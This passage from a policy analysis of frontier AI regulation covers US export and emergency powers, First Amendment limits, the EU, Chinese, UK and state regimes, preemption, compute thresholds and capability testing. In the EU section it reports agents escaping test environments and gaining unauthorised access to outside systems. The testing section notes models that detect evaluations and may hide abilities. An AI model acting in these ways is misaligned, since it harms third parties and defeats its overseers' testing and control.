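Members of Congress have tried to add the missing power. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over the internet if the Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it in August (*H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*).

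Opponents of the June letter cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not already have the power. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims. McCormick's office said only that the 2018 Act does not "explicitly" address remote access (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The older advisory opinions are better evidence because BIS was interpreting its own rules.

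BIS took a more cautious route in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. By controlling the chips, which are physical goods, BIS can limit the remote use of computing power without having to treat that use as an export.

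### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 covers more than exports. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department already uses the Act to stop Americans providing certain cloud services to Russia.

Using the Act against an AI model raises several problems. According to Harvard Law Review, an existing emergency declaration on communications technology, Executive Order 13873, is a poor match because it concerns imports from foreign adversaries. The president could declare a new emergency, but the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The Act would also be hard to use against a release to Americans because it depends on a foreign interest. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act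 does not authorise tariffs, a sign that the justices will not read it as a general power over the economy.

The Berman Amendment is a more specific obstacle, because it stops the president from using the Act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption. Legion argues in its complaint that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials too.

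Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack. That is generally true, but Congress applied the same limit to section 4817, one of the two powers Lutnick cited. The Secretary may not use that section to control any technology that the emergency powers statute exempts. If a court accepted Legion's argument about informational materials, the ruling would therefore also undermine part of the export-control case.

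The government has two good replies. First, the Treasury has long interpreted the exemption to cover only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a model generates its answers on request. Second, the exemption leaves out materials that the government controlled for national security reasons under an older export statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, so it is unclear how far the second reply still applies.

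### Are weights and outputs protected speech?

Congress could fill these gaps with a licensing statute, but developers would then challenge it under the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a restriction on speech before it happens). The judges expressed no view on object code. The ruling is not binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing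 took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that judges must also consider what the code does. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

Developers would have a weaker claim for weights than Bernstein had for source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do study weights, however, and a developer that publishes them is sharing research results. The government's best answer is that it wants to regulate what a model can do, not any ideas the weights express. An appeals court accepted similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Under that approach, a law must serve a substantial interest unrelated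 to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. A statute that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons would be easier to defend than one that lets officials consider a model's political opinions.

A model's outputs are harder for the government to restrict, because people read them as they would read anything else. A model has no constitutional rights, but its users have a right to receive information, and the developer can argue that choosing how the model answers is a form of expression. Courts have not settled whether outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company assert its users' rights.

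The government could reply that working attack code is a tool for committing a crime, and that the Constitution does not protect it merely because it is text. That argument is persuasive for attack code, but an approval requirement would hold back the whole model, including its answers about tax and poetry. To justify delaying those answers, the government would have to argue that the delay is short and that people can use other models in the meantime.

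### What must a prior restraint include?

If model weights or outputs are speech, requiring government approval before release looks like a classic prior restraint. The main precedent on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. The censor must also either approve the film or go to court within a brief, fixed period, and the court must then decide promptly.

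A review system modelled on drug approval would fail this test because it puts the burden on the developer and keeps the product off the market until the agency acts. The MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release is open to the same objection. A review system could meet the test if the agency had, for example, 30 days to either clear a model or ask a judge to block it.

Supporters can argue that *Freedman* does not fully apply. Maryland's censors judged each film by its message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit scheme for events in public parks did not need all of the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Clear standards and effective court review were enough. The government would say that testing whether a model can break into a computer network is similarly neutral. A developer would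 respond that evaluators are judging content, because they judge a model by reading its answers. If courts accepted the developer's argument, the government would need to show an exceptional danger.

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Courts may therefore tolerate a restraint on technical information that could cause a catastrophe, but the government's argument is much weaker if people can get the same capability from another model.

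### How much can Congress delegate?

Opponents could also argue that Congress had given too much of its lawmaking power to an agency. The Supreme Court allows Congress to delegate decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and it has not struck down a federal statute for breaking this rule since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three because Congress had set a general policy and placed limits on the agency.

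The objection that Congress would be delegating too much power is the weakest of the constitutional objections. A statute that defined catastrophic risk by the number of deaths or the amount of damage would very probably survive a court challenge, even if it left the technical tests to an agency. A bare instruction to block models that threaten national security would be riskier. To defend it, the government would cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which allowed Congress to give the president wide discretion over arms sales abroad, but that precedent gives less support to a rule about releasing a product to Americans.

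A related rule, the major questions doctrine, is a greater threat to the government's use of existing law. It requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Switching off a leading AI model worldwide is arguably such a power, and the 2018 Act does not mention AI models or remote access. The government's best answer is Justice Brett Kavanaugh's 2025 statement that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. But he was writing only for himself, and three of the six justices who rejected the emergency tariffs in 2026 relied on the doctrine. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new statute that explicitly grants the power.

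### What would need a new statute?

Under existing law, BIS can probably require a licence before a developer sends unpublished weights abroad or gives foreigners information necessary for a controlled item. BIS could also make these controls more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would face the same threshold.

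Export law gives much less support for a ban on foreign access to a hosted model, although the Remote Access Security Act would supply most of the missing authority. That bill covers only foreign users, so it would not create a general requirement of approval before release. Export law also imposes no general duty to submit a model for testing, and it does not let the government hold back a model because an American might misuse it or its developer might lose control of it. Congress would have to create those powers, either by requiring approval before release or by granting an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

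Without such a statute, a developer could comply with an identical letter and keep serving Americans if it could verify its customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June.

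## What can the EU, China, the UK and US states already require?

Of these jurisdictions, only China requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model to the public, and its officials test mainly for forbidden content. The European Commission does not approve releases, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand that a developer take a model off the EU market. The UK has no law specifically for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws that do not let officials block a release.

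| Jurisdiction | Does a launch need clearance? | Can officials demand information? | Can officials have a released model withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| China | In practice yes, for services open to the public | Yes | Yes, by suspending the service |
| UK | No | Only if the developer agrees | No power aimed at frontier models |
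| California, New York, Illinois | No | Yes, mostly through set reports | Not under their frontier laws |

### The EU: no approval, but a power of recall

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, it can also designate a model that the developer should have reported but didn't.

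A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can fall due before training ends. With the notice, the developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite its high capabilities. EY (2025) explains that the Commission then decides whether the developer has substantiated this argument. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the developer must comply but can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

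Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's recitals call for testing particularly before the first release. Most leading American developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a safety report by launch. Signatories promise not to go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable, but they do not need the AI Office to approve the report before launch.

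These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, using outside experts if it chooses. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

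It is unclear from the text whether the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a launch. The article does not require the model to be on the market already, so the Commission might use it against a model that had been released in the United States and was about to launch in Europe. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, Article 92 does not expressly give it that power, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore have a much better case for halting a staged release partway through than for stopping a model that only its developer had used.

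A developer would normally get a hearing first. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives developers the procedural rights in EU product-safety law. Under that law, a company usually has at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is urgent. By contrast, the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" before it asks for anything, and the Commission can then make the developer's promises legally binding. The US government reached a similar bargain with Anthropic, but through private talks and letters.

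The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, mainly affect other parts of the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 93. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were still being negotiated, also found that the high-risk delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93.

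### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

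Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. During the summer, one had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December it had still "only sent requests for information", although formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI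 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

These cases may decide how far EU law applies before a release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. The Commission could reply, based on the Act's text, that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". The first reply is stronger, because the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent that broke out by accident. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could recall a dangerous model after launch but do little about one that causes harm inside a laboratory.

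The Commission may also lack the staff to use its strongest powers often. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The advocacy group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In a November open letter, Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to learn to check claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, a developer that understates its training compute could avoid the systemic-risk duties unless the scientific panel noticed.

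### China: a filing that works like a licence

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. An April 2023 draft required the assessment before launch. The final text omits that timing requirement, and the term it uses for the procedure means a filing rather than a licence.

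Even so, companies wait for clearance. A developer applies to its local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the national office makes the final decision. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the regulator cleared it. The regulator has since registered hundreds of services. Under the Measures, officials can also make a company explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

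A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, set out what the assessment involves, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, the theft of trade secrets and privacy violations. A company has to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It can refuse no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer, which stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive.

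An approval process based on dangerous capability would test what a skilled and determined person could do with a model. The Chinese tests mostly check how it answers ordinary questions, so a model could pass even if an expert could use it to break into a bank's network. The 2024 document tells developers to pay attention to risks such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them.

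The two kinds of gate also cover different models. In China, even a weak chatbot needs a filing if it is open to the public, but the Measures exempt a far more capable model that a company uses only internally. The Measures also arguably don't cover a developer that publishes weights without running a service for people in China.

Some Chinese experts want frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, recommends this testing wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance. The report is evidence of expert support, but it does not represent any government's position, so it is not evidence that a law is coming.

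Opponents of requiring government approval in the US can fairly cite China as an example of officials using their power over releases to control political speech. But China's rules openly make political content a test for release, so officials there did not have to interpret a safety law too broadly to do this.

### The UK: access by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, often before release. It has no statutory powers, so it depends on developers agreeing to provide access, and they can legally refuse. It also cannot delay a release or withdraw a model, whatever its tests find.

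The UK government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not published a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had introduced a bill to create an AI Authority, without government backing. The Online Safety Act covers certain chatbots and lets the media regulator Ofcom ask a court to restrict access to some online services. That power deals with illegal content and the protection of children, so it would do little about a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

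UK testers who have a good relationship with a company may see a model earlier than an EU official who has to send a formal request. But they can't force a company to show them a model, so the UK's position would weaken if developers stopped cooperating.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are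 in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials some means of checking them. In one respect it goes beyond disclosure, because a company that promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk violates the law if it breaks that promise. California can therefore enforce a release limit that a developer sets for itself, but the developer can choose a lenient limit, and a $1 million fine is small for a company of this size.

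New York's legislature came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident and can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

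The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Ziosi groups it with New York's law as a framework inspired by California's SB 53. The three states therefore share an approach. Their differences matter mostly for compliance, and all three leave the decision to release a model to the developer.

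### Would federal law displace the state laws?

When acting within its constitutional powers, Congress can override (preempt) state law. A federal statute can set minimum requirements and let states be stricter, or it can bar stricter state rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

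The June draft of the Great American AI Act included a three-year preemption clause (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, covers fewer subjects but has no time limit. Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

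The word "new" could cause a dispute, because California might argue that SB 53 is an old obligation that was in force before the federal bill. That argument is hard to reconcile with the ban on *enforcing* state laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of the clause. A court would probably conclude that most of the three laws' requirements could no longer apply.

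The July bill would also override most state rules requiring approval before release, because its section on audits covers any requirement to obtain "approval" as a condition of release that is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. It may not override a flat ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York dropped, because such a ban need not involve disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. A developer would argue that Congress plainly meant to take over the subject, but the bill lists the areas it covers, and courts may hesitate to add another.

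Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. The July bill would replace much of the state law it displaced and go further in some respects. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and the largest would also need to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess their safety measures. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day.

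California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework duty months before a federal one replaced it, because Section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and undergo their first audits. Some companies might also escape the duty altogether, because the federal version applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, a test SB 53 does not use. Congress could fix both problems by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one applied to the same developer.

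Trahan's revisions of November 2026 would leave the state laws in force. A developer would then have to meet federal requirements as well as those of California, New York and Illinois, and a state that found the federal rules too weak could try to impose stricter ones. The drawback is duplication, since one incident could require separate reports on different deadlines. Trahan published a summary on 19 November and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). The wording will matter because a court can strike down a state rule that conflicts with a federal statute, even if the statute has no preemption clause.

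The July version, H.R. 9925, is still before House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

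## Which measurement should trigger review, and at what stage?

A sensible approval process would use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to choose which models to test, and use the test results to decide what happens next. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it is a poor basis for blocking a model because it does not show what the finished model can do. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they can be run only once a model exists, and they can give wrong results. Deciding when to test is harder, because a model can cause harm inside the company before release.

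### Four kinds of trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Newsom's request, recommends matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to protect startups could base the threshold on company size, while one worried about cyberattacks could base it on how well a model finds software flaws. The choice also depends on how early and how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. The number of users, for example, may show how much damage a faulty model could do, but nobody can count users before release.

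| Trigger | When it is available | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Cheap, and comparable between developers | Poor guide to what a model can do |
| Company revenue or spending | At any time, from the accounts | Spares small firms | Misses dangerous models that cost little to make |
| Tested capability | Once there is a model to test | Close to the actual danger | Tests can miss abilities |
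| Estimated risk | After testing both the model and its safeguards | Closest to what the law is meant to prevent | No agreed method of estimating it |

The working group advises against ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. DeepSeek was a small company when it produced an influential model, and a large firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would avoid covering such large firms but could still miss small developers.

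### Where the lines are

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations. A lower threshold, 10^23, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26.

A tenfold difference in the threshold can greatly change how many models it covers. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be above the EU line, and no known model was above 10^26 (Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). But the training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months.

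Experts who would go further than either law disagree even more about where to set the thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. The proposed thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25, and those for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27. At 10^25, one proposal would ban training that two others would only regulate.

The FRONTIER Act bill sets its requirements by company size as well as compute. Any developer of a model above 10^26 must publish a report when it releases the model. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers also need a safety framework and an annual audit. For a "very large" developer, which must hire an independent verification organisation, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and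 $10 billion in AI development spending.

A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would therefore not have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. This is a serious gap, because a company without products may be using its best model only internally. Anthropic's framework would cover this laboratory because it requires either high revenue or high spending.

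The bill's emergency power covers any model above 10^26 that poses an imminent "catastrophic risk", whatever the size of the company. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

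- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" could exclude a lot of harm. If a model helped criminals steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but a court might treat them as a thousand separate incidents.

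The definition also excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic argued in June that rival models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, but this would not meet the exclusion because the rivals are also foundation models. Anthropic would have to argue instead that help from a rival's chatbot is already "publicly available".

### How to estimate training compute

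For a standard language model, developers commonly multiply the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. The six is approximate. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

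6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is well above the EU threshold, so the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. It is only about a third of the way to the American threshold, so it would not count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act bill.

The same formula reproduces one of the European Commission's examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which the Commission put at 7.5 × 10^22 operations. For "sparse" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion for each token, its total would fall to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold.

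The European Commission's guidelines (2025) also describe a way to estimate training operations from hardware use. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reached. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of existing models, gives an example. In one small training stage, 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. At 30% of top speed, that comes to about 1.15 × 10^20 operations.

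The 30% is an assumption. For the project's larger model, the developers instead used speeds measured during the training of the smaller one, which gave a total 2.2 times higher than a uniform 30% would have. The choice had no legal effect because the total was still only 4.6 × 10^23. For a model close to 10^25, it could determine whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

### Why compute is a weakening guide

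Developers increasingly improve models after the original training run, through fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). The EU and the FRONTIER Act bill both count this later training. The model in the example would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the number used in its original training, to reach the American threshold.

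Counting compute is harder when a different company does the later training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The FRONTIER Act bill adds the compute from later training to the original total, with no minimum. A startup that made a small change to an open model above 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer, though it could argue that it had not "trained" the model in the bill's sense. The EU's rule burdens small firms less, but training below its threshold can still remove a model's safeguards or improve a dangerous skill.

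Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability much more. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in this way can reduce the compute needed by up to about 90%. A distilled version of the example model might need only 3.6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the EU threshold with similar abilities. Enlarging an existing model instead of training a big one from scratch can reduce compute by 20% to 76%. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

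A developer can also get better answers by using more compute each time the model runs. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more than usual can make up for about 100 times less training compute. This has limits and works better for some tasks than others, but neither the EU threshold nor the American bill's threshold counts compute used to run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that thresholds based on training therefore miss a class of highly capable systems. The omission is understandable, because a developer knows how much compute it used in training but not how much customers will later use to run the model.

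As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. It also misses more dangerous models as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so they could correct only the first error.

Compute is still useful for screening. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that it may work best as a cheap initial filter to identify developers that deserve closer attention. Data centre operators may also be able to check the compute a developer reports, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that governments were still relying on developers' own reports.

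### How a capability test becomes a decision

Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found these thresholds in nine of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Companies usually first describe how someone could use a model to cause a disaster, then decide which ability would make it much more likely.

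Thresholds for biological weapons depend mainly on who the model can help. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's lower threshold covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

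OpenAI's framework rates a model's cyberattack capability by how much of the work it can do alone. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful vulnerabilities. "Critical" includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

Evaluators then have to turn these descriptions into tests. For biology, they might compare the model's answers with those of experts, or run an "uplift trial", in which some novices plan a task with the model and others plan it without. For cyber, they might give the model a practice network to break into. If the results suggest the model has reached the threshold, the company asks whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough. If they don't, the company is supposed to hold the model back.

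Government reviewers would have to answer the same two questions, about a model's abilities and its safeguards. The argument over Fable 5 was mostly about safeguards. Evaluators should test a hosted model both with and without its safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the decision should rest on the test without safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards.

Many of the companies' thresholds are too vague for a regulator to enforce, so governments could not simply copy them into law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how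 to measure them. The study scored only written commitments, so a company may do better in practice.

Officials may also set a stricter threshold than the company does. They asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 although OpenAI judged it to be below "Critical", and OpenAI's framework allows the release of a "High" model once it has sufficient safeguards. A statute would have to specify which of these levels justifies holding a model back.

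### How reliable are the tests?

A test shows what a model did with the tools, time and instructions that evaluators gave it. A later user with better tools or a much larger computing budget may get more out of the model. A successful attack in a test is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

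Developers and outside evaluators also reported in 2025 and 2026 that some frontier models could tell when they were being tested. Such a model might behave better in a test than in normal use, or hide an ability. More capable models are likely to be better at spotting tests, so an approval test could work well on ordinary models but fail on the few that most need review.

Tests can also overstate the risk, since a model may do well on written questions about a pathogen without being much use to someone in a laboratory. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

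Even a fairly accurate test would hold back many harmless models. If developers submitted 200 models and 10 were dangerous, a test that caught 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would hold back 8 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones.

| | Held | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

About 70% of the models that officials hold are harmless, because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. A failed test should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone refuses a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. This would shorten the wait for many of the 19 harmless models, but it would add another judgement that could be wrong.

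The 2 dangerous models that officials clear may matter more than the 19 models they delay. A stricter pass mark might catch those 2, but it would also delay more harmless models. The stricter mark would be easier to justify for models whose weights will be published, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

### Before training, before internal use or before release?

Requiring approval before training can prevent dangers that later approval would come too late to stop, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist. But officials would have to decide based on the planned compute, the training data and the abilities of earlier models. They would miss skills that appear unexpectedly and dangerous models that need little training, and they would have little basis for refusing any particular project. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend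 development, but it would be hard to show that a model poses an "imminent" risk before training has begun.

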